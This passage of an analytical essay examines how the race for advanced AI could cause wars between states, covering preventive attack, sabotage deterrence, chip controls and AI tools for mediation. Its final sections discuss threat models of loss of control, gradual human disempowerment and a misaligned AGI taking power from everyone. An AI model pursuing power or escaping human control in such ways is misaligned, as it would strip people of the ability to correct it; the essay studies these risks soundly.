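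Espionage is the other reason. If a rival can steal the leader's software, the lead may disappear before it becomes an advantage. Aschenbrenner expects this to happen unless American companies improve their security. He thinks someone could explain the most important algorithms in a one-hour phone call, and that China could also steal a finished model. He regards this as a disaster, but in Powell's terms it should make war less likely, because a state that can copy its rival's AI doesn't need to bomb it. Espionage closes only part of the gap, however, because the thief still needs enough chips to run what it has stolen.

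### Would anyone attack?

Most specialists who have studied the question think a preventive war over AI is unlikely. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describe the conditions that make such an attack more likely. Another version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one.

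It seems plausible that the race to build advanced AI could start a war, and that the country in the lead could be the one to start it. A state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose and may have the weapons to attack at less risk.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to both conclusions. Only the United States had atomic bombs until 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union, although some Americans proposed it. The Kennedy administration considered striking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered it in 1969, but neither attacked. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons.

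Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give further reasons for doubt, although they oppose racing. Leaders have never seen a superintelligence and may dismiss the idea as science fiction. They might also be unable to destroy a rival's programme. The United States and China have the most advanced AI, and both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like a harmless computing project.

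But Rendall and colleagues add that leaders sometimes risk nuclear war when they fear a large shift in power, as Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if it were obvious that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. Past restraint is therefore only limited evidence about the future, because a government that has tolerated a rival's data centres for years could decide to attack within weeks of learning that they are running such an AI.

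### Win first

Aschenbrenner argues that the safest course is for the United States and its allies to win the race by a wide margin. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, because robot police and soldiers would never rebel and AI could check every citizen for disloyalty. He also thinks a lead of about two years would give the winner time to make its systems safe, while a lead of two months would force it to rush.

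He has little hope for a treaty. In the 1980s the superpowers could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI decided everything, a country that broke an agreement in secret could win outright, and both sides would know this. He therefore wants the United States to offer China a deal only once it is clear that America will win. China would accept limits on dangerous AI in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits.

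The argument about cheating is strong, but the proposed deal has the problem Powell describes. China would have to accept an American promise when nothing could force the United States to keep it. A Chinese government that expected this would have a reason to act earlier, while it could still do some damage. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be enormous at the start, and he hopes the offer would head off "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage.

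The United States could try to make its promise more believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* concludes that this would be very hard if rivals were sure that America would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. Reassurance could work much better if they were unsure, because it might keep their fear below the level at which they would attack, although official talk of dominance makes reassuring them harder.

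Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state racing to superintelligence runs a serious risk of great-power war unless its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, the state keeps its project secret, or the rivals think they could still win. They consider secrecy nearly impossible at the scale required. And a state that races because it thinks superintelligence is decisive can hardly expect its rivals to overlook this.

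Aschenbrenner most wants to avoid a close race. A larger lead gives the leader more time for safety work but gives everyone else more reason to attack. His plan works only if the American lead is large enough to be safe and China stays calm while it grows, and he doesn't explain why China would.

Rendall and colleagues also object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States, and that an American government might not use its lead to make AI safer. They note that the Trump administration has announced that it aims for "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

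### Threaten sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect great powers to sabotage any project that seems about to give a rival control. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) They compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and they think no great power would accept the Aztecs' position.

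Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War. The threatened responses escalate, starting with spying on a rival's project and then quietly disrupting it with cyberattacks. If that failed, a state could openly attack the power supply or computers of the rival's data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. Because these options already exist, Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the default situation of great powers, whether or not they have adopted it as a policy.

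They therefore oppose a secret American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A huge data centre in the desert would be impossible to hide, and it would invite the sabotage that the programme was meant to avoid by moving quickly. To keep the threats from escalating out of control, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear to each other in advance, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is making a bid for control.

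In Powell's model, this could work because sabotage slows the shift in power, which gives a declining state an alternative to war. In the first example, if sabotage could keep that state's future chance at 0.4 instead of 0.1, peace would be worth up to 210 rather than 120. But the state has to be fairly sure that sabotage will succeed. If it thinks the chance of success is x, peace is worth at most 120 + 90x, which reaches 190 only when x is about 0.78. A less confident state would still prefer war, even if sabotage took no resources and provoked no retaliation.

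It is hard to see where that confidence would come from. No obvious event marks the point at which ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Companies can spread their work across many data centres and keep copies of a model elsewhere, and bombing would not erase an algorithm that hundreds of researchers already know. Rendall and colleagues also find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

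Iran's nuclear programme shows the limits of sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium. Further sabotage and the killing of Iranian scientists followed, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Sabotage may have allowed more time for diplomacy, including the nuclear agreement of 2015, but it did not prevent war. Unlike China or the United States, Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

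*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that the deterrence strategy relies on threats of preventive war, and proposes that great powers restrain themselves, reassure each other and make their societies more resilient. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that the impulse to sabotage would exist even without the strategy, because no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting control. They argue that governments can only choose whether to manage that impulse.

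That reply is reasonable but incomplete. If states are going to spy on each other's AI projects and consider attacking them, it is better that they agree on which data centres are off limits. But announcing threats could also make states more likely to carry them out, since a government that has drawn a red line loses face if it does nothing when a rival crosses it. The strategy looks most dangerous when a state wrongly believes that a rival is close to superintelligence, and intelligence agencies can easily misjudge progress inside a secret laboratory.

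### Do not race

Rendall and colleagues think the United States should avoid a race altogether because it might lose, it might provoke a war, and rushing could cause people to lose control of AI. Much of their argument about war concerns how a race affects ordinary crises, even if no government decides on a preventive attack.

Racing would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think. Brundage calls the worst outcome a flash war, after the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading made American share prices plunge and recover within minutes. Each side's automated systems would react to the other's faster than people could follow, and the fighting could become serious before anyone used a hotline.

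A race would also make it harder to tell who is stronger, partly because the tests that researchers use to measure AI are often misleading. Weaker nuclear powers that were falling behind might be more tempted to automate their launch decisions.

These pressures are probably most dangerous in Taiwan, a disputed island that makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Aschenbrenner compares this to a world in which most of the uranium in 1960 lay under Berlin. A crisis over Taiwan could begin for reasons unrelated to AI, but both sides would find it harder to back down if they thought the winner would also control the supply of chips. Powell's model covers disputes like this one, in which what is at stake is a source of military strength. In the model, a concession weakens a state in the next round of bargaining, and the state will fight if the loss of strength would be large and sudden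 enough.

The case against racing is weakened by the fact that restraint by one country doesn't guarantee restraint by the other. Rendall and colleagues accept that states might not tolerate the monitoring an agreement would need, and that better algorithms could eventually let many groups build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Their advice is much easier to follow if China isn't racing, so it is important to know whether it is.

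*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make itself resilient enough to get through the arrival of AGI without a strategic disaster, whoever builds it first, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This may be the most realistic aim for a government that can't control its rival, but it does little to ease that rival's fears.

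### Are the United States and China racing?

American leaders often say that they are in a race to build advanced AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration's 2025 plan for AI was titled *Winning the Race*. Companies use similar language. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, praised actions that "slow geopolitical rivals".

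China's government talks about AI differently. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies race rhetoric, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Technology companies do much of the lobbying.

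The United States and China are clearly competing hard over AI in general, but there is much less evidence that China's leaders are aiming for the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner describes. Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Leading Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download, which would make little sense in a secret bid for world domination. However, Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main objective, and China's government could be doing things that it doesn't discuss in public.

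Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks AI could plausibly reach a point at which the leader's advantage becomes permanent, but he objects to presenting this as a contest that China has already joined.

Talk of a race could help create one through the security dilemma. If Chinese leaders hear every week that America intends to dominate the world with AI, they have a reason to start the programme that Americans already accuse them of having. Something similar happened around 1960, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. The United States went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built more than a thousand missiles of its own.

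Nobody has shown that American rhetoric has changed Chinese AI policy. Chinese officials also watch what the United States does, and chip restrictions are harder to dismiss as campaign talk.

### The fight over chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, though not consistently. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chip under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States isn't fully committed to a race either.

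It is unclear how much computing power China has. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that the Ascend 910B, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, was two to three times worse value for money than an equivalent Nvidia chip. He was unsure how many of these chips China could produce, but he thought the country could compete. He expected electricity and construction to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and over the previous ten years China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States had in total.

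Those estimates are more than two years old, and a count of chips alone would not show which country is ahead. Brundage points out that a country can operate a data centre in another country, and that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Either government could therefore misjudge how far ahead or behind it is.

Chip controls could raise or lower the risk of war. If they slow China's progress, American leaders have less reason to fear falling behind and less reason to cut corners or attack. But they may also convince China's leaders that their country is quickly losing ground and that the United States intends this.

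The most worrying precedent is Japan in 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer in response to Japanese expansion in Asia. Japan's leaders calculated that their fleet would run out of fuel within about two years, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor while they could still fight. China's position is much less desperate. It makes chips of its own, its army can function without Nvidia's, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons.

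Export controls may matter more for Taiwan. A war there would probably stop the island's chip factories. The less China is allowed to buy from those factories, the less it would lose, while American companies still rely on them for almost all their best chips. This is a reason to be careful with further restrictions, although concern for chip supplies probably won't decide whether China invades.

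## Could AI make peace easier?

AI that can turn people against a neighbouring group can presumably also make them like that group more, and software that tracks a rival's missiles could reassure a government as well as tempt it to attack. Experiments show that AI can make people somewhat more sympathetic to outsiders, and peacebuilders have used it to help people from opposite sides of a war agree on a few demands. The argument that AI could improve relations between states is still almost entirely theoretical.

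### Chatbots that build sympathy

*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* reports three experiments with 1,358 people in Britain and Kenya. One chatbot corrected misconceptions about refugees, another interviewed people about their own values, a third asked them to imagine what refugees go through, and a fourth had them role-play as a refugee. A control group chatted with an AI about everyday life.

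Role-play raised people's willingness to support refugees, compared with the control group, by 9.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 in Britain and by 12.6 points in Kenya, where more than 600,000 people live in refugee camps. Support for policies that help refugees rose by about 6 points in both countries. Correcting misconceptions had no clear effect in Britain, although presenting many facts had worked best in the large experiments on political issues. Role-play also raised willingness to support refugees more than a flyer of arguments about refugees did, so the conversation itself seems to matter.

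None of the chatbots changed people's general perceptions of refugees, including how threatening refugees seemed. People became more generous without becoming less afraid, which is a serious limit if Posen is right that groups attack mainly out of fear. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) reports a similar result for Latin American immigrants in the United States. A chatbot got other Americans to see themselves and the immigrants as less separate, but attitudes on such a heated issue seemed harder to shift in a short conversation.

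In the third refugee experiment, the researchers contacted British participants again after two weeks. Those who had done the role-play were 5.9 points more willing to support refugees than the control group and 9.6 points more favourable to policies that help them, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment was probably too small to show whether these differences were real, since the researchers calculate that they would have needed about twice as many people.

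Real contact between groups can also reduce prejudice, especially when people meet as equals and work towards a shared goal. Many people avoid it because they are anxious about it, as *GroupEnvoy* (2026) explains. AI can help by keeping these meetings civil. *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this in 2022, less than a year after the Taliban took power. The researchers put 128 Afghans into online groups of four, half Pashtun and half Tajik or Hazara, to draft proposals on subjects such as Afghanistan's frozen foreign assets. In three-quarters of the groups, a simple chatbot kept the discussion going, for example by asking about the merits of an idea.

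Participants rated how close a relationship they would accept with the other group, from 1 (marriage) to 7 (excluding them from the country). The average fell from 3.04 to 2.78 in groups with the chatbot and rose from 2.50 to 3.00 in groups without it, though that rise could be due to chance. The groups without a chatbot started out less prejudiced, so some of the difference may be scores drifting back towards the average. The participants were also paid graduates who spoke English, unlike most of the people who fight Afghanistan's wars.

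Warmer feelings toward some members of a group don't necessarily extend to strangers in it. In a 2020 study in northern Iraq, Salma Mousa found that Christians who played football with Muslim teammates became friendlier to Muslim players, but not much more willing to mix with Muslims outside the league.

### Helping opponents agree

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known AI mediator, the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on an issue. One language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members then criticise the best draft, and the system revises it.

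In experiments with 5,734 people, participants rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased than those of human mediators, and about 56 per cent preferred them. Groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only shared opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) adds that the statements took account of dissenting views rather than just repeating the majority's.

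*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines "common ground" as claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them. This is much less than reconciliation, but it is usually enough for a ceasefire. Critics worry that a system built to produce agreement will push people to agree. In a war, a statement that everyone can accept may leave out the injustice one side is fighting about.

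The Habermas Machine's participants were British people living in a country at peace. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues tried a similar method with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024, during the war in Gaza (*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025). Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first met separately online to discuss their values and what they would not tolerate. About 120 people then joined a shared dialogue, where they wrote statements anonymously and voted on each other's.

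Software ranked the statements partly by how much support each had in the group that liked it least. If 95 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another agree with a statement, it scores 40. A statement with 70 and 65 per cent scores 65 and ranks higher, so a large group can't simply outvote a small one. A language model then combined the top-ranked statements into a short list, which native speakers checked before everyone voted again.

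The participants agreed on five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 per cent support in every group, and ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. Even a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements had 84 per cent support in the least supportive group. The language model did the drafting in a few hours, a job that can take negotiators months.

The participants were already working for peace, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other Israelis and Palestinians would accept. Konya and colleagues also found that vague statements win agreement more easily than concrete ones, which is a problem when writing a peace treaty. But the case shows that the method can work between people whose communities are at war, in three languages and with very little trust.

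The United Nations has run more than 60 dialogues on the same platform since 2020, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. One supported the negotiations that led to Libya's ceasefire in October 2020, but nobody has shown that the dialogue helped. There is even less evidence about using AI as a mediator. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared AI and human mediators in a dispute between a buyer and a seller, but GPT-4o played the buyer and the human mediators were online workers rather than professionals.

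### Calmer social media

Changes to a social media feed can reach people who haven't signed up for a dialogue. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. They compared five ways of choosing posts with the platforms' normal feeds. One moved thoughtful and compassionate posts up and insults down, and another added articles from reliable news sources.

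On average, the new feeds narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees on a scale of 0 to 100, which would undo about two and a half years of rising American polarisation. Part of this came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. The feeds had no significant effect on empathy for the other side or on support for partisan violence, the outcome that matters most for conflict.

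Calmer feeds only slightly changed how long people spent on each platform, which helps the business case for them. Users spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, which would give a company some reason to hesitate. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and others who post for attention would adapt to what the algorithm rewards. That is plausible, but only the platforms could test it.

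### Would people at war use these tools?

Aid agencies such as the UN refugee agency and the Red Cross could easily afford to run the refugee chatbots, which used a small model that anyone can download. Getting people to talk to them would be harder, since most of these experiments paid their participants. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) offers one encouraging sign. American partisans had to choose between a conversation with the other side and an unpleasant task that involved thinking about their own death. They were more willing to talk to a chatbot that represented the other party than to a real member of it.

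In a violent conflict, people would also have to worry about who was reading the conversation. A record of who sympathises with the enemy would be useful to a militia or the secret police. Konya and colleagues kept their participants anonymous for this reason, and say fear of surveillance makes it hard to recruit a representative group in the region. Governments seldom want their citizens to feel sorry for the enemy during a war, and many could block the tool.

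Propaganda also needs to persuade fewer people than peace tools do. A few hundred people can start a riot, and they are the least likely to spend ten minutes imagining life as a refugee. Peace tools would probably have more effect on the neighbours those people try to recruit. In Rwanda, many killers joined in under pressure from people they knew, and somewhat more sympathy for the victims might have helped some of them refuse. These tools therefore seem most useful before violence starts or after a ceasefire, when there is time to reach ordinary people.

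### Could AI help governments understand each other?

Better analysis could help two governments agree more closely about who would win a war. In the earlier example, A put its chance of victory at 0.8 and B put A's chance at 0.5, which was too far apart for a settlement. If analysis moved those estimates to 0.72 and 0.57, A would accept as little as 62 of the 100 at stake and B would concede up to 67, so they could avoid a war even though they still disagreed about A's chances.

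The political scientist Sarah Kreps goes further, arguing that faster progress towards AGI could make relations between great powers more stable. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in the years before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what rivals can do or how they will react. The United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises under similar uncertainty from 1945 to 1962. Moving quickly would shorten this period if rivals could follow each other's progress through published test results and the size of training runs. Governments could then use AGI to simulate how a rival might interpret a blockade or what sanctions might lead to.

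Kreps accepts that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it. The argument also depends on timing. Kreps assumed in 2025 that AGI was probably 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of uncertainty to shorten. In the same collection, Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better than people by the end of 2027. Brundage thought this speed was dangerous because it makes companies cut corners on safety.

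A harder problem for Kreps is that a simulation is only as good as the information governments put into it, and governments have the same reasons to lie to a shared simulation as to each other. Clearer information can also alarm a government if it shows that a rival is about to pull far ahead, so faster and more open progress would be most reassuring between rivals who are roughly equal.

### Monitoring and binding promises

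AI could also help governments trust agreements by watching for violations. Monitoring matters most when each side fears a surprise attack. In Fearon's example, A had a 0.75 chance of winning if it struck first and a 0.45 chance if B did, so no settlement was stable. If reliable warning reduced the advantage of surprise so that those chances became 0.65 and 0.55, striking first would be worth 55 to A and 35 to B. Any settlement that gave A between 55 and 65 would then be stable.

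Shared monitoring worked in the Sinai desert after the 1973 war. American civilians ran a network of ground sensors in two mountain passes that an Egyptian or Israeli army would have needed for an attack, and both sides received the warnings. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979. AI could make such monitoring much cheaper by sorting through images and sensor data that would overwhelm a small team of observers.

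But knowing about violations doesn't stop them. International monitors in eastern Ukraine used drones and cameras, and recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 alone. The fighting continued because neither side expected serious consequences for breaking the truce. Drones also create new problems for ceasefires. Soldiers can't easily tell whether a drone over the front line is being used to monitor the truce or to choose a target. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026) gives negotiators and monitors options for dealing with such problems.

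Arms control has the same difficulty, because software that counts a rival's mobile missile launchers for a treaty also shows where to aim. *How AI Is Changing War and Peace* (Williams, 2026) lists ceasefire monitoring among the uses of AI in peacebuilding. *Emerging Technologies* (PRIF Blog, 2026) argues that people overlook what new technology could do for arms control, though the projects behind the article are still at an early stage. AI itself is especially hard to monitor because its military and civilian versions can be identical. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Kreps, point out that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets.

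In principle, AI could solve the commitment problem by making promises impossible to break. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two players who would normally betray each other can cooperate if each hands the decision to a program that can read the other program's code. Each program cooperates only if the other is identical. A rising state could similarly give an AI control of something valuable, with instructions to hand it to the other side if the state broke its word.

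An AI system might not hold a government to its promises, because the government could switch it off or replace it. A much stronger government would be the hardest to stop from doing this. Researchers also can't yet read a modern AI model's intentions from its code, as Tennenholtz's programs require. A system that made promises unbreakable would also make threats unbreakable, and a government that can't back down from a threat is very dangerous in a crisis.

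### Would abundance bring peace?

If AI makes everyone much richer, people may have less to fight over and more to lose from war. Suppose growth doubles what each side would lose in a war from 10 to 20, while the disputed prize stays at 100. In Fearon's model, the bargaining range then doubles from 20 points to 40, so the two sides can disagree more about who would win and still settle. Fearon and Laitin also found that poor countries have more civil wars. This is partly because their states are weak and perhaps partly because young men there have fewer alternatives to fighting.

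How the wealth reaches people seems to matter as much as how much there is. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that when coffee prices fell during Colombia's civil war, violence rose more in coffee-growing areas, apparently because lower wages made joining an armed group more attractive. When oil prices rose, violence increased in oil-producing areas, because there was more money to seize. Wealth from AI may be more like oil than coffee if it goes mainly to data centre owners and AI reduces the need for workers.

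Abundance from AI would probably help most with conflicts that start from poverty, and much less with disputes over status or holy land, which would stay scarce however rich people became. Only one country can be the most powerful, and rival groups can't each have sole control of Jerusalem. The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods, because their value depends on other people not having them. Europe was richer in 1914 than it had ever been, but its governments still went to war over security, allies and prestige.

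### Which use would win?

The skills that make AI useful for peace are largely the ones that make it useful for propaganda. A chatbot that helps people feel what a refugee feels could just as easily have them play the victim of an invented massacre by the neighbouring group. In experiments on X, Piccardi and colleagues made people's feelings warmer or colder by about the same amount, but warming them took a 91 per cent cut in the hostile posts they saw, while cooling them took a 23 per cent increase. This is only a hint that hostility is easier to produce, because the two estimates are imprecise and come from separate experiments.

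Telling the truth can help peacemakers. The synthetic contact experiments are based on the idea that partisans have an exaggerated picture of each other, so even an accurate portrayal should make the other side seem less bad. But false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones in the experiments on political issues, and in some conflicts the other side really has done terrible things.

Whether AI makes peace easier will probably depend mostly on who controls the feeds and chatbots that people already use. A company with hundreds of millions of users can reduce hostility without asking anyone to join a dialogue, and a government that controls such a company can increase it. Much will also depend on whether leaders gain from the conflict, since those who stay in power by stirring up fear have no reason to want a mediator.

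Peacemakers are also slower than propagandists because they need the trust of both sides. Konya and colleagues had Israelis and Palestinians jointly review the questions, the wording of the statements and the results. The process took about four months, whereas the false rumour in Mandalay led to two deaths within days.

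## When would conflict be a graver danger than technical failure?

War is clearly a graver danger than an ordinary AI malfunction. Comparing war with loss of control is much harder, and the answer depends mostly on whether people will be able to control very advanced AI. If they can't, it hardly matters which society builds it first, but if they can, the worst remaining dangers come from how its owners use it, including against each other.

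### Ordinary malfunctions

Flight-control software that acted on faulty sensor readings contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. By comparison, Ethiopia's civil war of 2020 to 2022 probably killed several hundred thousand.

Malfunctions may get worse as societies rely more on AI. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that AI could make fewer mistakes than people and still cause bigger accidents, if one fault can bring down a whole network of systems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert saw a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The panel's forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure to cause it, ahead of military systems.

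But fifty deaths is a very low threshold for a comparison with war. Malfunctions will probably be more common than AI-assisted wars, but most will do far less harm.

The main exception is a malfunction during a conflict. A chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo was dangerous because American forces were already at war in the region and ready to act on it. In peacetime, the same mistake might have led, at worst, to an inspection in port.

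### AI that obeys hostile owners

If governments learned to make AI do exactly what they want, two hostile governments would have better weapons, better planning and more persuasive propaganda, but their dispute would remain. Their conflict would be a graver danger than loss of control only if the AI stayed under their control during a war, something prevented them from reaching a settlement, and AI made war much more destructive or much more likely.

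The condition that people can control the AI is easy to overlook. In a comment on Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), Rob Bensinger imagines someone who tries to use AI to become a dictator but fails to align it. Bensinger would count the result as an accident, because the would-be dictator's wishes make no difference to what the AI does. People who worry about a hostile power getting superintelligence often assume, without saying so, that this power will have solved alignment.

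Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, argues that AI could make war far more destructive, and ranks war as the biggest threat among AI catastrophes that people cause. New technologies have often done their worst damage in wars, and several dangerous weapons that AI could improve look feasible soon. In the near term, Martin worries most about biological weapons and cyberattacks, where AI can help through software alone and many more groups could gain access. Autonomous drones and automated command systems come later on Martin's list, followed by new kinds of nuclear weapons and weapons in orbit.

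In one of Martin's illustrative stories, the United States and China race to build AGI and develop AI-designed weapons along the way. China then invades Taiwan, and the war that follows does more damage than a nuclear war would have done.

Martin left AI takeover out of the comparison, so the ranking can't show that war is a graver danger than loss of control. The ranking's scores, from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for the chance of existential catastrophe, are also based on what Martin calls initial intuition. The analysis is more useful as a list of ways a war could go wrong than as a measure of how likely each is.

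### Rival powers that cannot defeat each other

Several states might have comparable AI, so that none could defeat the others. This need not lead to disaster, since the United States and the Soviet Union got through four decades in a similar position. The standoff would be most dangerous if it lasted a long time and the balance of power kept shifting.

Fast scientific progress could cause such shifts. OpenAI warns in a paper on international security that nobody has the institutions or experience to handle "a century of military science occurring every decade". Each new weapon might briefly look decisive, and the state without it would have to decide whether to fight before its rival could use it. Even if that decision didn't lead to war, the state would soon face another like it.

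A small yearly risk also adds up. If the chance of a great-power war is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. Most of the danger from loss of control, by contrast, might come when people first build superintelligence, and fall as they learn to control it. Then a lasting rivalry could eventually become the larger danger, even if it looked smaller in any one year. But the danger from loss of control may well not fall, because later systems will be more capable and more groups will be able to build them.

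### Losing influence without a faulty system

People could also lose their say over the future through competition between societies and companies, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes a version of this in which companies hand over more and more of their management to AI to avoid falling behind their competitors. The automated companies trade mainly with each other, faster than anyone can follow, and eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

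*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that ordinary people have influence partly because others need them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and artists need an audience. If AI can fill these roles, a strike or a refusal to fight loses much of its force, and a government has less reason to care what its people want. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, the paper says the danger comes from several social systems interacting, "each individually moving away from human influence and control".

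Rivalry would push societies to replace human officers and officials with AI, because a country that insisted on keeping humans in these roles might fall behind one that did not. Rendall and colleagues argue that states seeking influence abroad will probably build the most powerful AI systems, and that systems that don't prioritize gaining power will tend to lose out to those that do. Such competition could end in catastrophe even if each system is aligned.

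Bales adds that AI may work best when its target is easy to measure, such as a country's economic output. An industrial policy that raises output but pollutes the air would then look like a success.

Conflict would be a graver danger than technical failure only if AI were cheaper or better than people at most of the work that gives them influence, and societies that held back from using it suffered heavily as a result. People would also have to fail to agree on limits, even after they noticed what was happening.

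This last condition is probably the most doubtful. AI that served its owners should be able to warn them where they were heading and help them negotiate a way out. But each country might still wait for the others to stop first, as fishing fleets do when they overfish. And the people who own the AI may be content with a world in which nobody else has much influence.

This outcome resembles loss of control, because people could no longer correct the systems that run their lives. But it is not a technical failure in the usual sense, because fixing any one of those systems would not prevent it. It isn't quite intercultural conflict either, since it could happen between societies that don't hate or fear each other.

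### One society in charge for good

A single society could use AI to permanently subjugate all the others, perhaps without much fighting if they saw that resistance was hopeless. Aligning AI successfully would make this easier. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI might take power from everyone, while an aligned one would give the people who control it more power than anyone can plausibly be trusted with.

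The ruling society would need a lead large enough to disarm every rival, and its rulers would have to use their power badly. Their rule would also have to survive the kinds of coups, succession struggles and changes of heart that ended earlier empires. Aschenbrenner fears obedient AI police and soldiers, which could remove most of these threats to their rule.

Martin considers such permanent global tyranny fairly unlikely, partly because totalitarian states are rare, and finds a modest increase in authoritarian rule more plausible. The Forecasting Research Institute found some support for the latter. If AI progresses rapidly, its median expert sees roughly a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That would be terrible for the people living there, but much less severe than one regime ruling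 the world.

Whether permanent subjection would be worse than loss of control depends partly on values. Nobody could recover from a loss of control that killed everyone, whereas a conquered people might outlast its conquerors. But a regime that could not fall might suppress other languages and religions for as long as humanity lasted, and some people would consider that as bad as extinction.

### How success at alignment changes the ranking

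Conflict could become a greater danger than loss of control without becoming more likely, if technical work makes loss of control less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of loss of control this century is 10 per cent and the chance of a catastrophic war is 5 per cent. If technical work cuts the chance of loss of control to 2 per cent and leaves the chance of war unchanged, war becomes two and a half times as likely as loss of control.

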